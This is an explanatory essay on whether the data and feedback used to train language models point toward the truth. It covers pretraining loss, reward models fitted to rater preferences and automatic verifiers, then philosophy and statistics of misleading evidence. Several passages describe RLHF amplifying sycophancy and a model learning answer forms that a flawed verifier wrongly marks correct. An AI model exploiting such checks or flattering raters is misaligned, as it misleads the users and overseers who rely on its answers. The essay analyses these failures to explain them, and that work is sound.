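# Do the training data and feedback given to AI models point toward the truth?

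## What does a model learn from, and what would it mean for that to point toward the truth?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that its output fits a body of data more closely or earns higher scores. Unless the model looks something up, its answers about chemistry or geography come from these adjustments, not from facts that someone entered one by one.

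A model's *training signal* is whatever it has to fit or score well on. The three most important kinds are text that the model learns to predict, comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, and right-or-wrong marks that a program assigns automatically. Developers usually apply them in about that order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly published models, describes a long first stage of training on ordinary text, followed by supervised fine-tuning (text prediction again, but on examples of good answers), training on preferences between answers, and training on automatic marks.

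Commercial developers disclose less, but their training data looks similar. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists web crawls, synthetic text and preference data, and puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the same size range and mentions web text and material that experienced professionals created for training. People, programs and other models produced all of this data, and any of them can be wrong.

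### The capital of Pennsylvania

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked several groups of people yes-or-no questions about the fifty US state capitals. Most respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because they recalled only that it is a large, historically important city in the state. The minority who disagreed probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Both groups were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident votes did not correct the result. When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the majority correctly agreed.

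Many people make the Philadelphia mistake for the same reason, which makes it a useful example for distinguishing the target question, the ground truth and the training signal. The *target question* is the question about the world that developers want a model to answer correctly, together with its possible answers, here the cities of Pennsylvania. The *ground truth* is the correct answer. It does not depend on the training signal, so Harrisburg would still be the capital even if every web page named Philadelphia. Of the three, training uses only the training signal.

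### Text to predict

In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, its corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining makes small, the cross-entropy loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text, $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, and $x$ is a piece of text drawn from $p$. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came. It is lowest when $\hat p$ equals $p$, that is, when the model has matched the frequencies in the text.

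A corpus can contain the mistaken claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because people who believe it write it down. Suppose (the proportions are invented) that the corpus completes the sentence "The capital of Pennsylvania is" with Harrisburg 70% of the time and Philadelphia 30% of the time. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 on that word, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns 99% to Harrisburg and 1% to Philadelphia is closer to the truth but has a higher average loss, 1.39. Training therefore moves the model away from near-certainty about the right answer and toward the 70/30 split. This does little harm if the model then outputs its most probable answer, which is still Harrisburg. If the proportions were reversed, training would make Philadelphia the most probable answer.

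A model might learn to make errors even from a corpus with no false sentences. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents a framework in which uneven frequencies create shortcuts. When one name appears with a topic much more often than another, the model can favor the frequent name even if the prompt supports the rarer one. For example, Philadelphia presumably appears near "Pennsylvania" far more often than Harrisburg does, mostly in true sentences, so a model might name Philadelphia when asked for the state capital.

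Models can also make errors when nothing in their training data is false. Kalai and colleagues grant that large corpora contain many factual errors, which models may copy, but their main result concerns error-free text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Such a corpus doesn't point away from the truth, but it contains too little information for the model to learn the answer. Kalai and colleagues also note that large models seldom err on facts that texts mention frequently, so a current model very probably answers "Harrisburg" to the Pennsylvania question. The Pennsylvania example makes its mechanism easy to see, but the questions where that mechanism does damage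 are likely to be more obscure.

Models are trained on far more text than any other signal. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter model and 45 billion in everything that came after the text stages, a ratio of about 130 to 1. But the later stages exist because a comparatively small amount of data can change how a model answers, so the amount of data doesn't measure its influence.

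### Comparisons turned into scores

A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it uses crowd workers for this task, which it calls "preference selection". No company can hire enough people to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on the comparisons. The reward model scores each answer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that score highly.

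The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the two scores counts. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model amounts to finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

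A rater who believes that Philadelphia is the capital will tend to pick the answer that names it. If 60% of raters did so, the best-fitting scores would put "Philadelphia" about 0.41 points above "Harrisburg", because inverting the formula gives a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$. The reward model has learned exactly what the comparisons contained, but the formula has no term for which city is the capital. More generally, Shapira and colleagues call a consistent lean in a reward model learned from comparisons a "statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". Training the main model against those scores can then strengthen the lean.

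The rater can be a model instead of a person. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, obtained their preference data. They collected candidate answers from about twenty outside models and from their own, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the four ratings, so truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4o, was only one part of the score. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and they sampled the rejected one from the rest. OLMo 2 then learned from these pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

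### Right-or-wrong marks

For questions with a short, definite answer, developers can use a *verifier* instead of opinions. It marks each answer right or wrong, and the mark is the reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical verifier for mathematics, which extracts the final answer from the model's response, standardizes the notation, and compares the result with a reference answer. For computer code, the verifier runs the program against a set of tests.

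Training on such marks usually compares several attempts at one question. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the key lists Harrisburg and only one attempt in four gives that answer, that attempt gets about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so the model becomes more likely to answer Harrisburg. If whoever compiled the key had relied on memory and listed Philadelphia instead, the same arithmetic would push the model toward Philadelphia. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises.

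*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between $V$, the verifier that developers have, and $V^*$, a hypothetical verifier that always gives the correct verdict but is often too expensive to use or impossible to build. The model maximises its average reward from $V$, while its true performance is the average reward that $V^*$ would have given. The experimenters could track both numbers only because their task was sums of decimal fractions, where the correct answer is trivial to compute. For most of what people ask a language model, true performance can't be measured this way.

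### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

A verifier can mark a wrong answer right (a *false positive*) or a right answer wrong (a *false negative*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each kind of error its own rate, which is worth doing even in a toy case.

Imagine a crude program that takes the last word of an answer, with any punctuation attached, and checks whether it is exactly "Harrisburg". A clerk then copies the marks into a file and occasionally slips. Ten answers to the Pennsylvania question might come out like this:

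| Answer | Correct? | Mark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | yes | right | none |
| It is Harrisburg | yes | right | none |
| The capital is Harrisburg | yes | right | none |
| Harrisburg. | yes | wrong | false negative |
| It is Harrisburg. | yes | wrong | false negative |
| Pittsburgh | no | wrong | none |
| It is Philadelphia | no | wrong | none |
| Philadelphia | no | wrong | none |
| Philadelphia | no | right | false positive |
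| Philadelphia, not Harrisburg | no | right | false positive |

Two of the five correct answers were not marked "right", a false-negative rate of 40%, and two of the five wrong answers were, a false-positive rate of 40%. A correct answer still had a 60% chance of being marked "right", compared with 40% for a wrong answer, so the marks point toward the truth weakly and on average.

But the average combines two kinds of error. Two answers read "Philadelphia" and received different marks. Nothing in the answers explains the difference, which came from a slip by the clerk. Egashira and colleagues define such *random error* as error that is independent of the question and the answer, given the correct verdict. The other three errors are *systematic*, because the program will reject every answer that ends in a full stop and accept every answer that ends in "Harrisburg" without one, including an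 answer that denies Harrisburg is the capital.

A model can learn to predict a systematic error but not a random one. The two rates therefore stay constant throughout training if the errors are random, but can change if they are systematic, as the model picks up habits that trigger or avoid them. A model trained on these marks might learn to leave out full stops, which is harmless. But the program gives it no reason to prefer "Harrisburg" to "Philadelphia, not Harrisburg", and if it settled on the second form, nearly all of its answers would be false positives.

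Real verifiers make this kind of mistake. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran four verifier set-ups on them. A trailing full stop or line break was a very common cause of rejection. One of the four also accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, but never when it was smaller. It allowed an error of one part in ten thousand, which is at least 1 for numbers that large.

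The same distinction applies to text and to raters. Typos in web pages and raters' stray clicks are roughly random, so they largely average out over enough pages or clicks. The mistaken belief that Philadelphia is the capital recurs whenever the question comes up, so a model that fits its training data or feedback well will learn that belief too.

### A good fit to the wrong thing

A model can learn the wrong thing even from data with no false statements. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in real chest X-rays with their original disease labels. They selected the images so that every enlarged heart came from one way of taking the picture and every normal heart from another. The training loss fell normally, and accuracy reached 97.9% on validation images with the same link between disease and technique. On test images that broke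 the link, accuracy dropped to about 40%. The experiment shows that a model can fit correct labels almost perfectly without learning to recognise what they describe. Because the researchers deliberately made the link perfect, the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen with ordinary hospital data.

A low loss or a high score thus measures how well a model matches its training signal, and a model could match that signal perfectly and still be wrong about the world. The signal is often good evidence, as the majority's votes on Columbia were, but sometimes it is misleading and makes a false answer more probable, as the majority's votes on Philadelphia would. Training signals contain both kinds of evidence, usually without any label to tell them apart. How often and in what way these signals differ from the truth is therefore an empirical question as well as a philosophical one.

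## When is evidence misleading, and about which hypothesis?

Comparing probabilities is enough to distinguish misleading evidence, such as the majority's vote on Philadelphia, from good evidence, such as its vote on Columbia. Let $P(H)$ be the probability of a hypothesis $H$ before an observation $E$, and $P(H \mid E)$ its probability given $E$. The philosopher Pruss, in a blog post, defines $E$ as *misleading* about $H$ if $H$ is true and $P(H \mid E)$ is lower than $P(H)$, or if $H$ is false and $P(H \mid E)$ is higher. Under this definition, the same observation can be misleading about one hypothesis and not about another.

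Evidence can be true and still be misleading. Daoust's *False Beliefs and Misleading Evidence* gives the example of a woman who knows that it is raining and infers that the pavements are slippery, unaware that the city has fitted anti-slip strips. Some philosophers hold that evidence strong enough to justify a belief can't be misleading. Daoust replies that even weaker evidence can raise someone's confidence in a falsehood, which is enough to make it misleading.

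Evidence can be misleading even when it is interpreted correctly. Bandyopadhyay, Brittan and Taper (2016), in *Veridical and Misleading Evidence*, quote an example from the statistician Royall, in which a medical test is positive for 94% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. A positive result is therefore 47 times as probable if the patient has the disease. This *likelihood ratio* is the same when the patient who tests positive is healthy. A doctor who treats that patient's result as strong evidence of illness has interpreted it correctly, and in Royall's words, "it is the evidence itself that is misleading".

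The likelihood ratio is connected to the definition by Bayes' theorem, which in its odds form reads

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. If $H$ is true, $E$ misleads about it exactly when the last fraction is below 1.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compare $H$ with a particular rival instead of with its negation, which can change whether evidence counts as misleading when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose that Harrisburg, Pittsburgh and Philadelphia start out equally probable as the capital of Pennsylvania, and that a respondent would name Philadelphia with probability 0.3 if the capital were Harrisburg, 0.1 if it were Pittsburgh and 0.9 if it were Philadelphia (invented numbers). If the respondent names Philadelphia, the probability of Harrisburg, the actual capital,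 falls from 33% to 23%, so the answer is misleading about Harrisburg. But the answer also favors Harrisburg over Pittsburgh by three to one, so it helps anyone choosing between only those two cities.

Even with a single hypothesis, the rate of misleading evidence depends on which results go into the count. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a tuberculosis test that is right 99.9% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, in a population where 93 people in a million have the disease. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 999, yet it raises the probability of tuberculosis only to 8.5%. So one test result in a thousand misleads, but more than nine in ten of the positive ones do. Both rates describe the same test. (The chapter also discusses theorems on how often strong evidence can mislead.)

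### Why inconclusive evidence always misleads about something

Pruss calls evidence *incomplete* if it leaves at least one hypothesis with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Nearly all evidence is incomplete in this sense. He proves that every piece of incomplete evidence is misleading about some hypothesis.

If $E$ is false, the proof is short, because conditioning on $E$ raises the probability of $E$ itself to 1. (The post mistakenly says the probability falls to zero, but this doesn't affect the result.) Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be evidence, and *Evidence and truth* (White, 2023) examines an argument by Juan Comesaña that it can. The case where $E$ is true is more interesting.

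Pick any hypothesis that $E$ leaves uncertain. If it happens to be false, take its negation, which is just as uncertain. Either way this gives a true hypothesis $H_1$ with $P(H_1 \mid E)$ below 1. Now let $H$ be the hypothesis "not-$E$, or $H_1$ and $E$". It is true, because $H_1$ and $E$ are both true. Its probability before the observation is $P(\neg E) + P(H_1 \wedge E)$. Given $E$, the first half is impossible, so the probability of $H$ is simply $P(H_1 \mid E)$. Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

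$$P(H) - P(H \mid E) = \left(1 - P(E)\right)\left(1 - P(H_1 \mid E)\right)$$

The first factor is positive because an observation that was certain beforehand changes no probabilities and so isn't evidence. The second is positive by the choice of $H_1$. So $E$ lowers the probability of the true hypothesis, $H$.

For example, let $E$ be the majority's vote that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that it is. Suppose the vote had a 50% chance of coming out this way, and that Columbia has an 80% chance of being the capital given the vote. Then $H$ is the claim that either the majority did not vote for Columbia, or it did and Columbia is the capital. The probability of $H$ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 before the vote and 0.8 after it. It drops because $H$ would have been true automatically if the vote had gone the other way, and the vote ruled that out.

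Nothing is wrong with the vote. If Columbia had a 60% chance of being the capital beforehand, the same observation that lowered the probability of $H$ from 90% to 80% raised the probability that Columbia is the capital, which is what people care about, from 60% to 80%. Pruss concludes that misleading evidence of this kind is a normal part of reasoning with incomplete information and not an evil.

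### Which hypotheses should count?

One might still hope to say that evidence is *mostly* not misleading, in the sense that it moves most hypotheses the right way. In the Columbia example this can be checked by hand. With the numbers above there are four possible situations:

| Situation | Probability before the vote |
|---|---|
| Majority votes for Columbia, and it is the capital | 0.4 |
| Majority votes for Columbia, and it is not | 0.1 |
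| Majority votes against Columbia, and it is the capital | 0.2 |
| Majority votes against Columbia, and it is not | 0.3 |

Each hypothesis about the vote and the capital can be written as a list of the situations it allows. Eight are true, because their lists include the first row. One of these allows all four situations, so it is certain from the start. The vote seems like good evidence about the other seven, because it raises the probability of six and lowers that of only one, Pruss's $H$.

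But the record depends on how finely we divide the situations. Suppose we split each row into thousands of equally probable variants that differ in some irrelevant way, such as the exact temperature in the room. This creates vastly more hypotheses, most of them arbitrary collections of variants that nobody would think of. The vote is about as likely to lower the probability of one of these as to raise it, so the share of true hypotheses whose probability it lowers approaches one half, even though the vote is just as good evidence about Columbia as before. The claim that "most evidence is non-misleading" is neither true nor false until we specify which hypotheses count.

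One fix is to weigh all hypotheses together. Pruss (2021), in *Misleadingness simpliciter*, notes that learning almost any truth leads a rational person to some new false belief. Someone who already believes a falsehood $p$ and then learns a truth $q$ will typically start to believe "$p$ and $q$", which is false. Since this hardly makes $q$ misleading in any interesting way, he proposes to call a proposition misleading overall only if learning it lowers a person's total *epistemic utility*, a measure of how good their beliefs are from the standpoint of truth. A standard score for a probability is its squared distance from 1 if the hypothesis is true, or from 0 if it is false. Added up over the eight true hypotheses in the Columbia example, this error falls from 1.00 to 0.16 after the vote, so by that measure the vote is not misleading overall.

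A truth can be misleading evidence. Pruss imagines that a billion people have taken a very beneficial medication and that he samples 100,000 of them at random. About 20 should have died within a week from all causes, but by extraordinary bad luck 50,000 did. He now rationally believes that the medication is very harmful. He has also learned that half of his sample died, but this truth matters little except as evidence about the medication. As Pruss describes their view, the philosophers Lewis and Fallis want to measure epistemic utility so that learning a truth never makes a person worse off. The medication case seems a strong reason to resist this, because a person who learns an unimportant fact and becomes seriously mistaken about a drug is worse informed, at least about anything they are likely to need.

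The case also shows that the verdict depends on importance, which depends on what someone wants to know. It is usually simpler to choose a question, list its possible answers, and ask whether the evidence raised the probability of the correct one. This excludes Pruss's $H$, because "the majority did not vote for Columbia, or it did and Columbia is the capital" isn't an answer to any question people ask. The verdict then holds only for the chosen question.

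### Counting items and weighing them

Evidence usually comes in many pieces, so even after we specify the question, the number of pieces that point toward the truth can be a poor guide to whether the evidence as a whole does.

Suppose a sign appears in 10% of cases if $H$ is true and in 1% of cases if $H$ is false, and that $H$ is true. When the sign appears, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of $H$, which raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to 91%. When it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which is slight evidence against $H$ and lowers its probability from 50% to 48%. Because the sign is absent in 90% of cases when $H$ is true, 90% of single observations are misleading about $H$.

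If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. The average contribution of one observation when $H$ is true is

$$0.1 \ln 10 + 0.9 \ln \frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.230 - 0.086 = +0.14$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The average is positive although nine observations in ten are negative, because it takes about 24 absences to cancel a single appearance. In a typical run of a hundred observations, with ten appearances and ninety absences, the combined likelihood ratio is about 1.9 million to one in favor of $H$. A person who took a majority vote among the hundred observations would reject $H$ with great confidence and be wrong.

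What counts as one item also depends partly on how the observations are recorded. If someone records the same observations in batches of ten, a batch favors $H$ whenever the sign appears in it at least once, which happens 65% of the time. The share of misleading items then drops from 90% to 35%, but the weight of the evidence stays the same. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that, for a run of 25 throws, multiplying the likelihood ratios of five shorter sequences gives the same ratio as the whole run.

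Pieces of evidence that each point toward the truth can mislead when combined. Suppose there are two possible witnesses to a crime, but only one person could easily have seen it. If the suspect is guilty, each witness testifies against him with probability 0.5, but both do with probability only 0.05. If he is innocent, each testifies with probability 0.2 and both with probability 0.15, because anyone who wanted to frame him would probably have bribed both. Either testimony alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is evidence of guilt. Together they have a ratio of one third, which is evidence of innocence and therefore misleading if he is guilty. A claim about how often evidence misleads thus has to specify whether it is about single items or a person's total evidence.

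### Is evidence a guide to truth?

Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, argues that people who want to know what the world is like should believe what their evidence supports. She describes this thesis as anti-skeptical and far from trivial. It follows, she argues, that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support it. Philosophers call this combination *epistemic akrasia*, from the Greek for weakness of will.

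Horowitz's main example is a detective, Sam, who has worked all night and correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner then tells him that nine of his last ten late-night analyses were sloppy, so his evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt. If Sam accepted this and stayed confident that Lucy did it, he would have to think he had reached the truth by luck or that his evidence was misleading. She thinks neither conclusion is reasonable here, because a detective's evidence is normally *truth-guiding*. When it justifies high confidence in a proposition, the proposition is usually true, and when it justifies low confidence, the proposition is usually false.

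She allows an exception for evidence that is *falsity-guiding*. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) reproduces her example. A dart can land only on the points of a grid, and the thrower can see where it landed to within one point up, down, left or right. It lands on (3,3), so the thrower knows that it is on (3,3) or one of the four neighboring points, and treats these five as equally probable. Let "Ring" be the hypothesis that it landed on one of the four neighbors. Ring has a probability of 80%, but it is false. If the dart had landed on (3,2) instead, Ring would have been true, but the thrower would have had a different set of five points to consider. Only (3,2) in that set belongs to Ring, so Ring's probability would have been 20%. The same is true of the other three neighbors, so the evidence supports the wrong verdict on Ring at all five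 of the original points. A thrower who understands this can reasonably be confident both that Ring is true and that the evidence doesn't support it.

Horowitz's test concerns the *level* of probability that the evidence supports, whereas Pruss's definition concerns the *change* in probability. On a board of 21 by 21 points, the example shows how far the two can differ. Before the throw, Ring has a probability of 4/441, or about 0.9%.

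| Where the dart lands | Number of points | Ring | Probability of Ring given the evidence | Judged by level (above or below 50%) | Judged by change (above or below 0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On (3,3) | 1 | false | 80% | wrong | wrong |
| On a neighbor of (3,3) | 4 | true | 20% | wrong | right |
| One step further out | 8 | false | 20% or 40% | right | wrong |
| Anywhere else | 428 | false | 0% | right | right |

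The evidence is right about Ring at 436 points over the whole board when judged by level, and at 432 when judged by change. It is right at none of the five points that the thrower can't rule out when judged by level, and at four of them when judged by change. The evidence is therefore falsity-guiding only when judged by level over those five points. Hawthorne and colleagues note that the evidence correctly supports low confidence in Ring almost everywhere on the board, so Horowitz's claim has to be limited to the possibilities that are still open.

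They also argue that falsity-guiding evidence isn't what makes akrasia rational. In one of their counterexamples, a pointer indicates one of 100 points on a circle, and the observer can read it to within two points. The pointer is at 10, so the observer knows only that it is somewhere from 8 to 12. The hypothesis that it is at 8, 10, 12 or 14 is true and has a probability of 3/5 on this evidence. But the observer's evidence would have made the hypothesis improbable if the pointer had been at 8, 9 or 11, which are three of the five positions the observer can't rule out. So the hypothesis is probably true and also probably improbable on the evidence. Yet the evidence would be misleading about the hypothesis at only one of the five positions, 8.

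Hawthorne and colleagues consider a broader definition that Horowitz could adopt, on which a hypothesis is falsity-guided if it is improbable in most of the open situations where it is true. They reply that it would then be a matter of logic that nobody can be confident in "$p$, and $p$ is improbable on my evidence" unless $p$ is falsity-guided, so the definition would no longer explain anything. The definition also doesn't cover the pointer, where the hypothesis is probable in two of the three open situations where it is true.

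Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, also rejects Horowitz's exact formulation but keeps what he considers her basic insight, that irrationality need not be a sign of inaccuracy. His example is Chitra, a student whose professors have convinced her that past experience never gives rational support to a belief, although beliefs based on it are generally accurate. She is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, and also that this confidence is irrational. Her evidence misleads her about what is rational but not about the sandwich. Christensen thinks her attitudes are the most rational available to her, and that akrasia seems absurd in ordinary cases only because people rightly expect rational and accurate beliefs to go together in those cases.

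Sam's case is different, since bad reasoning would make his conclusion about Lucy less reliable. But his partner's warning gives him little reason to think the evidence points to the wrong person. In *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, Leon suggests that Sam could become less confident about Lucy, or suspend judgment about where the evidence points. That seems right, because doubting one's ability to read evidence is different from thinking the evidence is misleading. The general dispute remains open, and *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions*, a forthcoming article, argues that akrasia is always impermissible because of the connection between well-supported belief and truth.

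### Misleading evidence in the history of science

Horowitz's thesis seems to fit badly with the many theories that scientists accepted on good evidence and later abandoned. In *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist*, Frost-Arnold (2019) argues that many past scientists went wrong because their total evidence was unrepresentative or otherwise misleading. He expects scientists today often face the same problem. He calls evidence misleading when it raises the probability of a hypothesis that isn't even approximately true, though he admits that this simple account has difficulties and that he has no full definition.

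One of his examples is Ptolemy, who considered whether the Earth moves around the Sun. If it did, the stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody observed any shift, so either the Earth stood still or the stars were almost inconceivably far away. Ancient astronomers reasonably preferred the first explanation. The second was correct, but astronomers didn't detect parallax until 1838.

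Better instruments didn't always help. In the eighteenth century, John Needham boiled gravy in sealed containers and later saw what looked like tiny living creatures in it, which suggested that life could arise from non-living matter. His opponent Lazzaro Spallanzani saw none. Needham had the better microscope, which could show particles jiggling in the liquid as if they were alive, so his additional data led him away from the view scientists hold today.

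The main rival to Frost-Arnold's explanation comes from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that past scientists went wrong because they chose the best theory they had thought of, and the correct one wasn't among them. Frost-Arnold replies that Ptolemy had thought of a moving Earth, and that Daniel Bernoulli had published roughly the modern theory of gases in 1738, about a century before scientists accepted it. Even where nobody had thought of the later theory, thinking of it might not have helped. A physicist who proposed quantum mechanics in 1800 would have had no evidence for its extra complications, because all available observations were of systems too large to show quantum effects. But Frost-Arnold grants that Stanford's explanation fits some cases, such as general relativity, which accounted well for the existing data as soon as Einstein proposed it. He also accepts that bias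 can lead scientists to reject a theory that their evidence favors.

The parallax example is a natural case of the pattern in Pruss's proof. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an ancient astronomer gave a moving Earth a probability of 50% and very distant stars a probability of 20%, and treated the two as independent. The absence of parallax rules out only the combination of a moving Earth and nearby stars, which had a probability of 40%. The other probabilities then change as follows:

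| Hypothesis (all true) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth moves | 50% | 17% |
| The stars are very distant | 20% | 33% |
| The Earth moves and the stars are very distant | 10% | 17% |

The observation misled astronomers about the Earth's motion, but it pointed the right way about the distance of the stars, and even about the conjunction that states the whole truth. Frost-Arnold counts it as misleading because he asks which theory of the cosmos astronomers should have accepted, and it misled them on that question. Unlike the hypothesis about Columbia, which is a logician's construction, whether the Earth moves was among the most important questions in astronomy.

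Horowitz and Frost-Arnold therefore disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz's claim that evidence usually points to the truth is about ordinary propositions, such as which suspect committed a theft, while Frost-Arnold's claim is about the fundamental theories of a science, judged by everything a scientific community knew at one time. Such theories cover speeds, sizes and temperatures far beyond those anyone has observed, so an unrepresentative sample is much more likely to mislead about them than about a theft. Frost-Arnold also agrees that the ancient astronomers reasoned well, and following the evidence can be the best available policy even on questions where it often fails.

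Frost-Arnold's examples show that total evidence can mislead on important questions, but not how often it does. He mostly selects episodes in which scientists accepted a theory that later proved false or rejected one that later proved true. Estimating a rate would also require a list of the theories that scientists tested and got right. *Antirealism*, a chapter that defends the opposite view, objects that arguments from past failures treat the fallibility of inductive reasoning as a certainty that it will fail, and that the enormous body of evidence for the best current theories strongly supports their truth. This objection applies less to Frost-Arnold than to bolder antirealists, because he claims only that misleading total evidence is frequent. But supporting even that claim requires a list of theories to count, and he doesn't supply one.

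## Why should more evidence favour the truth, and when does it not?

Probability theory limits how often evidence can mislead a learner who meets certain conditions, although nobody has measured how often it misleads scientists. These limits are the main reason to expect more data to bring a learner closer to the truth. They are quite strict, but a learner can easily fail to meet the conditions without noticing.

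### A true hypothesis gains on average

Suppose a hypothesis $H$ has a probability of 50%, and a test is right 80% of the time whether $H$ is true or false. If $H$ is true, the result is positive with probability 0.8, which raises the probability of $H$ to 80%, and negative with probability 0.2, which lowers it to 20%. The test is wrong one time in five, but on average it raises the probability of a true hypothesis from 50% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

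Something similar holds for any observation. Let $\pi$ be the probability of $H$ beforehand (the prior) and $q(x)$ its probability after the observation $x$ (the posterior). Bayes' theorem gives $P(x \mid H) = P(x)\,q(x)/\pi$, so the average posterior when $H$ is true is

$$\sum_x P(x \mid H)\, q(x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\sum_x P(x)\, q(x)^2 = \pi + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\pi}$$

The last step works because the posterior, averaged over all possible observations, equals the prior. The average of $q^2$ is therefore $\pi^2$ plus the variance of $q$. A variance can't be negative, so the average posterior of a true hypothesis is at least its prior. In the example, the posterior is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.09 and the gain is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18.

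Pruss's proof that inconclusive evidence always misleads about something doesn't contradict this, because he picks his hypothesis to fit the result. If his contrived hypothesis about Columbia is true, its probability, averaged over both possible votes, still rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

However, evidence can favour the truth on average even when most observations are misleading, as in the earlier example of a sign that seldom appears. A stronger result concerns how badly evidence can mislead.

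### Strong evidence seldom favors a falsehood

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the data under the true hypothesis and $P_1$ the distribution under a false one. Let $S$ contain every possible data set that favors the false hypothesis by a factor of $k$ or more. Each $x$ in $S$ then has $P_0(x) \le P_1(x)/k$, so

$$P_0(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P_0(x) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in S} P_1(x) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

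because the probabilities under $P_1$ can't add up to more than 1. Statisticians call $1/k$ the universal bound. According to Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, Royall proposed to treat a likelihood ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and one of 32 as strong. Evidence that favors a falsehood this much has a probability of at most 12.5% and 3.1% respectively. Royall's medical test comes close to its own limit, since 2% of healthy people test positive and the bound for a ratio of 47 is 2.1%.

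The true risk is often much lower. For normally distributed data, *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Blume and Choi, 2017) gives the worst case as $\Phi(-\sqrt{2 \ln k})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is about 2.1% for $k = 8$ and 0.4% for $k = 32$.

The risk also depends on the size of the sample. If two normal distributions have means half a standard deviation apart, Blume and Choi's formula gives the following probabilities of evidence that favors the wrong one by a factor of 8 or more:

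| Observations | Probability of strongly misleading evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 17 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 400 | about 1 in 10 million |

A very small sample rarely provides strong evidence for anything, and a large one almost always favors the truth. The reason is that the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up. When $P_0$ is true, each independent observation contributes on average

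$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_1) = \sum_x P_0(x) \ln \frac{P_0(x)}{P_1(x)}$$

in favor of the truth. This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is positive unless the two distributions are identical. By the law of large numbers the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the truth grows without limit. A learner who gave the true hypothesis any probability above zero at the start will end up nearly certain of it.

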